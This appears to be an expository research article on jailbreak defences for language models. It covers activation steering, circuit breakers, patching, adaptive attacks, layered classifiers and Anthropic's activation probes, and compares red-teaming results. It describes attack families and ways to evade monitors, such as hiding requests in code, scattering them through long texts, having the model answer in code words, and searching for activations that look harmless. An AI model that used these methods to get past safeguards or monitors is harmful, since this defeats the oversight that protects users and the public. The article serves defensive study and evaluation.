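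The next table gives safety scores over all twelve attacks, where 100 means no answer was harmful. CC-Delta and ordinary steering could use any settings that lowered scores for general knowledge, instruction-following or fluency by no more than 10 points.

| Model | No defence | Ordinary steering | CC-Delta | Safety reminder in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 53.9 | 60.4 | 63.3 | 60.1 |
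| Gemma 2 9B | 56.2 | 70.1 | 70.5 | 63.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.5 | 67.4 | 74.1 | 77.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 53.3 | 57.3 | 70.4 | 64.1 |

CC-Delta's gains are modest. On Llama, a few sentences reminding the model to behave responsibly worked better than CC-Delta and caused no measurable loss, while circuit breakers matched CC-Delta at 74.3. Against iterative rewriting, CC-Delta raised Llama's safety score from 17 to 32 within the same limit. Raising it to 67 caused losses of up to 25 points.

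Features learned mostly from personas also helped against persuasion and rewriting attacks, which would be surprising if each family of attacks exploited a separate weakness. The paper's method also had its clearest advantage over ordinary steering on the unseen attacks. But a fixed push towards caution would help against many attacks whatever their causes. The main drawback was weaker instruction-following, and compliance with some 16,000 harmless prompts also fell as safety rose, though more slowly.

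The same paper found circuit breakers far more damaging than Zou and colleagues did, with fluency near zero on three of the four models. Some of this damage is intended, because the paper measured fluency on answers to harmful requests, which circuit breakers are meant to interrupt. But instruction-following also dropped by 19 and 46 points on the two Gemma models, so some of the damage is unintended.

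### Training against every known attack

If jailbreaks exploit many weaknesses, developers should keep collecting attacks and patching against them. Patching does work on the attacks they have collected. In Pan and colleagues' training runs, 160 examples of each attack cut the success rate of most attacks tested to 5% or less.

Patching known attacks can leave a model open to others. *Jailbreak Foundry* reports that models with strong average results can have narrow, severe gaps. Attacks on OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B succeeded in 9% of attempts on average, and half of the 30 attacks never succeeded, but one that hides the request behind several steps of reconstruction succeeded 82% of the time. Patching would produce uneven results like these, although a model with two or three weaknesses, some of them repaired, could show the same pattern.

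Williams-King and colleagues object to patching because a new jailbreak takes little effort to write, and bloggers maintain lists of them, whereas a defence takes data, training and testing. They compare the search for jailbreaks with the search for unknown flaws in ordinary software, where defenders fall behind if new attacks take much less effort than new defences. One well-known phrase for overriding a developer's instructions worked on OpenAI's models for 22 months. They recommend investing heavily up front in designs that remove a whole class of flaw, as memory-safe languages do. This advice depends on correctly identifying which jailbreaks form a class.

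Patching can also create new wrong triggers, as it did in Pan and colleagues' model, which learned to refuse prompts partly because they looked like known attacks. In Chua and colleagues' results, plain refusal training raised the code obfuscation score by about 10 points on both models while sharply lowering the other scores. These are single training runs, so the increase may be partly noise, but it is a reason to retest old attacks after each patch.

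### Why fixed attacks flatter a defence

All of the results so far come from attacks that existed before the defence did, with the partial exception of iterative rewriting, which adjusts its prompts to the model's replies. A real attacker can study the defence and adapt to it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection this way, including circuit breakers. Using human testers and automated searches tuned to each defence, they got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time. Most of the original papers had reported attack success near zero.

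A fixed set of prompts overstates robustness even before anyone tailors an attack. Suppose a defence stops 95% of the prompts in a benchmark, and an attacker can write new ones that each have the same 5% chance of working. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 50 succeeds is

$$1 - 0.95^{50} \approx 0.92$$

An attack tailored to a defence does better than a fixed set of prompts, because each failure helps the attacker choose the next prompt. Benchmarks also tend to reuse prompts that worked on earlier models, so a defence can score well by blocking those prompts.

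Attacks can also defeat defences that read or change a model's activations. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) describes attacks that search for both a harmful answer and activations that look like those of a harmless prompt. Such attacks have beaten detectors that use thousands of activation entries. The paper also reports that other researchers broke both published circuit-breaker models on every request after making three changes to an attack that Zou and colleagues had already tried. That attack alters the numbers the model receives in place of words, so nobody could run it through a chat window. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), from Google DeepMind, likewise describes fixed defences as brittle against an attacker who knows how they work.

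Chua and colleagues did not test HARC against attacks designed with knowledge of the coupling, and they say such a test is necessary before anyone makes strong claims about deployment. Code obfuscation already evades HARC by activating neither direction, so an attacker could search for other prompts that do the same. Latent Guard has a similar weakness, because an attacker with the model's weights could search for prompts that lower its score.

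The one-mechanism view recommends a single repair at the point all jailbreaks share. Even if the view is correct, an attacker who gets past that repair can then use every family of jailbreak. Separate safeguards take more work to build but are harder to defeat, provided they don't all rely on the same signal.

### What a wrong classification costs

An attacker who knows several techniques will use the one that works best, so the average over attacks is a poor guide to the protection a defence provides. The strongest remaining attack is a better one. For HARC the two tell different stories:

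| Model | Average attack score, before and after | Strongest attack, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.0% → 9.2% | 65.5% → 29.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 63.2% → 13.3% | 74.8% → 34.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 61.8% → 6.4% | 78.8% → 24.2% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 52.3% → 14.8% | 64.7% → 43.8% |

Code obfuscation is the strongest attack on every model after training. On Qwen2.5 72B, the average attack score fell by 72%, but the best available attack's score fell by only 32%. A developer who believed in one mechanism and tracked the average would think the problem was nearly solved, even though the training would have much less effect on attackers who had switched to code.

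The opposite mistake is to patch each family separately when one repair would cover several. HARC reduced the success rates of rewriting, persuasion and nested fiction to between 1% and 6% on Llama without training on any of them. Treating them as three weaknesses would have meant collecting three sets of examples and training against each, with more risk that the model would over-refuse or learn to recognise styles instead of harm. This approach mainly wastes money and time and annoys users, but it also leaves the model open to new variants until somebody gathers examples of them.

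Even a developer who knows how many weaknesses there are can put a safeguard at the wrong stage. Strengthening the link between recognising harm and refusing does little against a disguised request that the model never recognises as harmful, though it might work well against a persona prompt that the model already recognises as harmful. The reverse is true of a better detector of disguised harm. Either defence would look like a failure if tested only on the attack it doesn't address.

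Mistaking several weaknesses for one is the hardest of these errors to notice, because a good average hides it. That favours starting with a shared repair, since it takes little effort and the evidence for some transfer is strong, and then measuring each attack family separately. Any family that still works needs its own repair, and the families already repaired then need retesting. In Qwen, for example, the preference-training patch that halved the success rate of code obfuscation made the other three attacks work again.

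## What can be learned about deployed systems from outside

The activation studies used open models, mostly small ones, because anyone can download an open model and read its activations. A company that sells access to a model shows outsiders little more than the model's answers, and it also adds safeguards around the model. A successful jailbreak of a commercial product may therefore have got past several defences, and a failed one may have got past every defence except the last.

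### Several safeguards, one visible result

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, lists four layers of protection against cyberattack requests for Claude Fable 5, a model it released in June 2026. They are safety training, access controls, monitoring after the fact, and classifiers, which are separate AI systems that read a conversation and can block it. Only safety training changes the model itself. For a jailbreak to succeed, the model has to comply and the classifiers have to miss the exchange:

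$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{model complies}) \times P(\text{classifiers miss it} \mid \text{model complies})$$

An outsider can estimate only the left-hand side. The next table gives three invented systems that would look the same from outside.

| Invented system | Model complies | Classifiers miss it | Attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak refusal, strong classifiers | 40% | 2% | 0.8% |
| Strong refusal, no classifiers | 0.8% | 100% | 0.8% |
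| Moderate refusal and classifiers | 8% | 10% | 0.8% |

An outsider may not know which model answered. When Fable 5's classifiers flag a cybersecurity request, the system passes it to an older model, Opus 4.8, and Anthropic says that Fable 5 therefore performs much like Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tests. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) attacked both models with four families of automated jailbreak and 7,826 harmful requests. Some of the cybersecurity answers reported as Fable 5's may have come from Opus 4.8.

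The same study found that fixed obfuscation attacks almost never worked, and that most successful attacks adapted to the model's replies. Newer models may recognise disguised harm better than the small open models trained by Chua and colleagues, which remained vulnerable to code obfuscation. But the result would be the same if a classifier blocked the disguised requests and the model behind it were as vulnerable as before.

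People also disagree about what counts as a jailbreak of a deployed system. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed a prompt-based jailbreak shortly after Fable 5 launched, and that Anthropic said it was not a real one.

### How long experts need

In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk dated 1 December 2025, Xander Davies measured safeguards by how long experts need to beat them. Davies's team at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, looks for universal jailbreaks, which work on many harmful requests. The team has found one for every system it has tested. The times below come from the talk and from the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published later that month.

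| Comparison | Easier case | Harder case |
|---|---|---|
| One model: other harmful requests and biological misuse | About 10 minutes | About 5 hours |
| Two providers' recent models, biological misuse | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours |
| Two models released six months apart, biological misuse | About 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |

These are rough measures, as Davies says, and each depends on what the attackers already knew. In the last comparison, the 10-minute jailbreak was a publicly known attack, while the seven-hour one was new. The times measure how long it took to get a model to comply with harmful requests, and the Institute warns that compliance may not reflect the real risk, because an answer can be inaccurate or too hard for a novice to use.

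Davies attributes the gains to targeted effort by companies, such as extra classifiers and training, rather than to models becoming more capable. The evidence comes from a public competition in which people attacked many models. The models' scores on GPQA, a test of advanced science questions, explained only about 10% of the variation in their resistance to attack (R² = 0.097). Capability can even help an attacker, because a capable model may understand a language or an encoding that a weaker monitoring model does not, as the UK AI Security Institute notes.

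In 2023, Wei and colleagues attributed the success of encoded attacks to gaps in the model's safety training. But in a system with classifiers, an encoded request may succeed because the classifier cannot read it. These two problems need different fixes, and a developer could not tell from a list of successful prompts which fix to make.

Systems released since the talk seem harder to break, although attacks have improved too. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Four months later, Anthropic said government and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak.

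### A production safeguard that reads activations

Companies can read their own models' activations, and some now use them to block jailbreaks. The most detailed public account is Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, January 2026), which describes a system that protects against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

An earlier system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used one classifier to screen prompts and another to screen answers. Attackers could get past it by scattering a harmful request through a long harmless text, such as a codebase, and having the model reassemble it. They could also have the model answer in code words, so that the answer looked harmless to a classifier that had not seen the prompt. These methods made the model less useful to the attacker. In tests of two such attacks, Claude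 Opus 4's accuracy on GPQA fell from 74% to 32% under one and 49% under the other.

Cunningham and colleagues replaced both classifiers with a single exchange classifier, which reads the prompt and answer together while the model is still writing. It was more robust but cost 50% more to run than the earlier system. To save money, they had a small classifier read every exchange and pass only the suspicious ones, about 10% of traffic, to a larger one. The small classifier cost a third as much per exchange as the larger one, so it accounted for 0.33 / (0.33 + 0.10), or about 77%, of the total cost. The obvious next step was to replace it with something that cost almost nothing to run.

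#### The probe

A linear probe adds very little computation because it reuses activations the model has already computed. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier.

The probe gives each token a score $z_t$, which is higher when the exchange looks more harmful. In training, the researchers average the scores of 16 consecutive tokens to get $\bar z_t$. One token that scores 8 among fifteen that score −2 gives an average of about −1.4, so a single odd token doesn't trigger the alarm. The training loss then weights each position by its own score:

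$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t w_t\, \ell(y, \bar z_t), \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t}}{\sum_{s} e^{\bar z_s}}$$

Here $y$ records whether the exchange as a whole is harmful, and $\ell$ is the penalty for a wrong prediction. A harmful exchange often starts with harmless text, so its label doesn't fit every passage, and the weights correct for this. If the opening scores −3 and a later passage scores 3, the later passage gets $e^6$, or about 400, times as much weight. Training therefore barely penalises the probe for treating the opening as harmless. In a harmless exchange, the same weighting heavily penalises a confident false alarm.

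In the final system, the probe watches every exchange and sends about 5.5% of them to an external classifier, a version of Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then combines the two scores:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}$$

Suppose the system blocks an exchange when the combined score is above zero. If an attack gets the external classifier to score −3, it still has to keep the probe's score below about 2.5 to get through. The attacker would see only whether the answer appeared, and could not tell whether both parts had missed the harm or one part's low score had offset the other's high score.

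The combination worked better than two external classifiers together, because the probe's scores were less closely correlated with those of the external classifier.

#### Cost and red-teaming results

Cunningham and colleagues tested each version by red-teaming, or having people deliberately attack it. Participants looked for a single method that would get the system to answer eight questions about these weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

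| System | Computing cost (earlier system = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Production requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The clearest result is that the final system uses about a fortieth as much compute as the exchange classifier. It refused 0.05% of real requests in a month-long trial on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Cunningham and colleagues compare this with 0.38% for the system published in 2025, but their own version of that system refused only 0.073%, and the two-classifier version refused a smaller share than the final system.

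The evidence on robustness is good but thinner. Red-teamers spent about 1,700 hours on the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours, but none that got answers to all eight questions in the required detail. If the final system were as vulnerable as the earlier one, 198,000 attempts would produce about 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The two systems also guarded different Claude models, and the questions and rewards changed between rounds, so the comparison is uneven. Even a clean result would not rule out universal jailbreaks. No jailbreak from the paid programme got full answers to every question from the two-classifier version, but experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it using automated tools and substantial effort.

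On a set of about 7,000 recorded red-team exchanges, a probe that read every layer let through about 1.4% of attacks. Its success resembles that of circuit breakers, which disrupt the activations behind harmful answers. Both act while the model is writing, when many attacks have already had their effect. The probe's result suggests that activations usually carry information about harm by the time a harmful answer appears, as they did in Chua and colleagues' small models. But it doesn't show that the attacks share a cause. Cunningham and colleagues held out exchanges by red-teamer, not by technique, so the probe may have trained on the same families of attack it was tested on.

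### Subjects, fixes and other models

Jailbreaks take longer for some subjects than others, and this is the most striking outside evidence on how many weaknesses there are. If a single signal controlled refusal and nothing else protected the model, a universal jailbreak for other harmful requests might be expected to work on biology too. Davies's five hours against ten minutes seem to contradict this, but companies often build classifiers for biology alone, which would explain the gap even if the model's refusals were equally weak on both subjects. The model may also recognise some kinds of harm better than others, as Zhao and colleagues' harmfulness directions suggest. We can't tell from jailbreak times which explanation is right.

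Fixes are more informative if the developer says which part of the system was changed. In June 2026, Amazon researchers reported a technique that bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that a new classifier blocks that technique in over 99% of cases but causes more false alarms in routine coding. This doesn't show whether the classifier stops other techniques. Even if it does, it could be detecting the subject of the request while the model remains as easy to jailbreak as before.

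OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, come closer, because some were run on the model without its production classifiers. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, up from 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that training against some automated attackers also made the model more resistant to others left out of training. One of the held-out groups, which OpenAI describes as quite different from the attackers used in training, adapts over several turns.

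That is the best published evidence of transfer in a leading commercial model, and it fits the one-mechanism and few-stages views better than the view that each attack exploits a separate weakness. It is weaker than it looks, because different attacking programs can still rely on the same personas and disguises, and OpenAI groups its fixed tests by subject rather than by family of attack. The fixed prompts also came from programs that OpenAI had told to jailbreak earlier GPT models, so the comparison with those models favors the newer one. Over-refusal seems to explain only a small part of the improvement. On biology, the model's score for answering harmless requests fell from 0.989 to 0.978, while its safety score on the most severe requests rose from 0.943 to 0.998.

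OpenAI also tested the whole system. Old cybersecurity jailbreaks and systematic variations on them no longer produced working exploits, but searches for new techniques found more jailbreaks, which OpenAI then patched. These results are consistent with all three views, because the new techniques might exploit weaknesses that the earlier fixes never touched or a single weakness that those fixes only partly repaired.

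Transfer between models is similarly ambiguous evidence. The UK AI Security Institute found that basic, widely available jailbreaks still work on some recent systems and not on others. A prompt that works on two companies' products may exploit a refusal signal that both models learned, or neither company's classifiers may cover it. If it fails on the second product, the company may have blocked that particular prompt. Angell and colleagues found that personas transfer better than ciphers, which is stronger evidence because they could also compare the models' representations.

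Severity ratings don't show whether jailbreaks exploit the same weakness either, because they grade jailbreaks by their consequences. Anthropic's draft scale scores a jailbreak on the capability it adds, the number of tasks it works on, the effort it takes to use and how easily others could find it. In two of Anthropic's invented examples, a model finds the same famous software flaw, once in 2021, before other tools could, and once today. The second scores zero because any scanner can now find the flaw, although the model does the same thing in both cases.

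### What someone with access could publish

A developer could learn much more by recording the result at each layer. For each family of attack, it could report how often the model alone refused, how often the probe and the external classifier each caught the exchange, and how often all three failed. These figures would distinguish the three invented systems in the first table. OpenAI has already let outside testers see which stage of its safeguards had blocked an attempt. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one model released in two forms with different levels of safeguards, so a tester with access to both could run the same attacks on each. Any difference in success rate would come mostly from the added safeguards.

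The layer results would show where an attack got through, but not how it affected the model. To measure the effect, the developer could switch off the classifiers, collect successful jailbreaks from each family, and publish their average readings on the harm and refusal directions, alongside those for plain harmful and harmless requests. It could do this without releasing the prompts or the model's weights. The readings would show whether persona jailbreaks still leave the harm signal high in a current commercial model, and whether code obfuscation still leaves both the harm and refusal signals low.

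Both companies already have the tools for this. OpenAI's activation classifiers detect signs that the model is about to produce harmful content, and a separate check then determines whether to block it. OpenAI trains the classifiers separately for each model because activation patterns differ between models.

To test transfer directly, Anthropic could also retrain Cunningham and colleagues' probe several times, leaving out one family of attack each time, and report how many of the omitted family's exchanges the probe caught. Harmless exchanges in the same form would serve as a control, as in the audit described earlier. Good results would show that harmful exchanges leave a common trace. The developer would need the audit's repair experiments to find out whether the attacks also have a common cause.

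After a patch, a developer could rerun its archive of old jailbreaks with the patch on and off, and report the change for each jailbreak family and for refusals of harmless requests. The developer should say whether it patched the model or a classifier, and give the date and version of both. Anthropic changed the boundary of Fable 5's biology classifier after launch so that it blocked far fewer harmless requests. An outsider who ran the same test before and after that change might have thought the model itself had changed.

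Publishing the full results, including which attacks get past which layer, would show attackers where to start. OpenAI withholds parts of its internal safeguards report for this reason. An independent auditor could instead see the full results, group the attacks that the same repair stops, and publish only the number of groups, how much the groups differ between models, and how much the repairs increase refusals of harmless requests.
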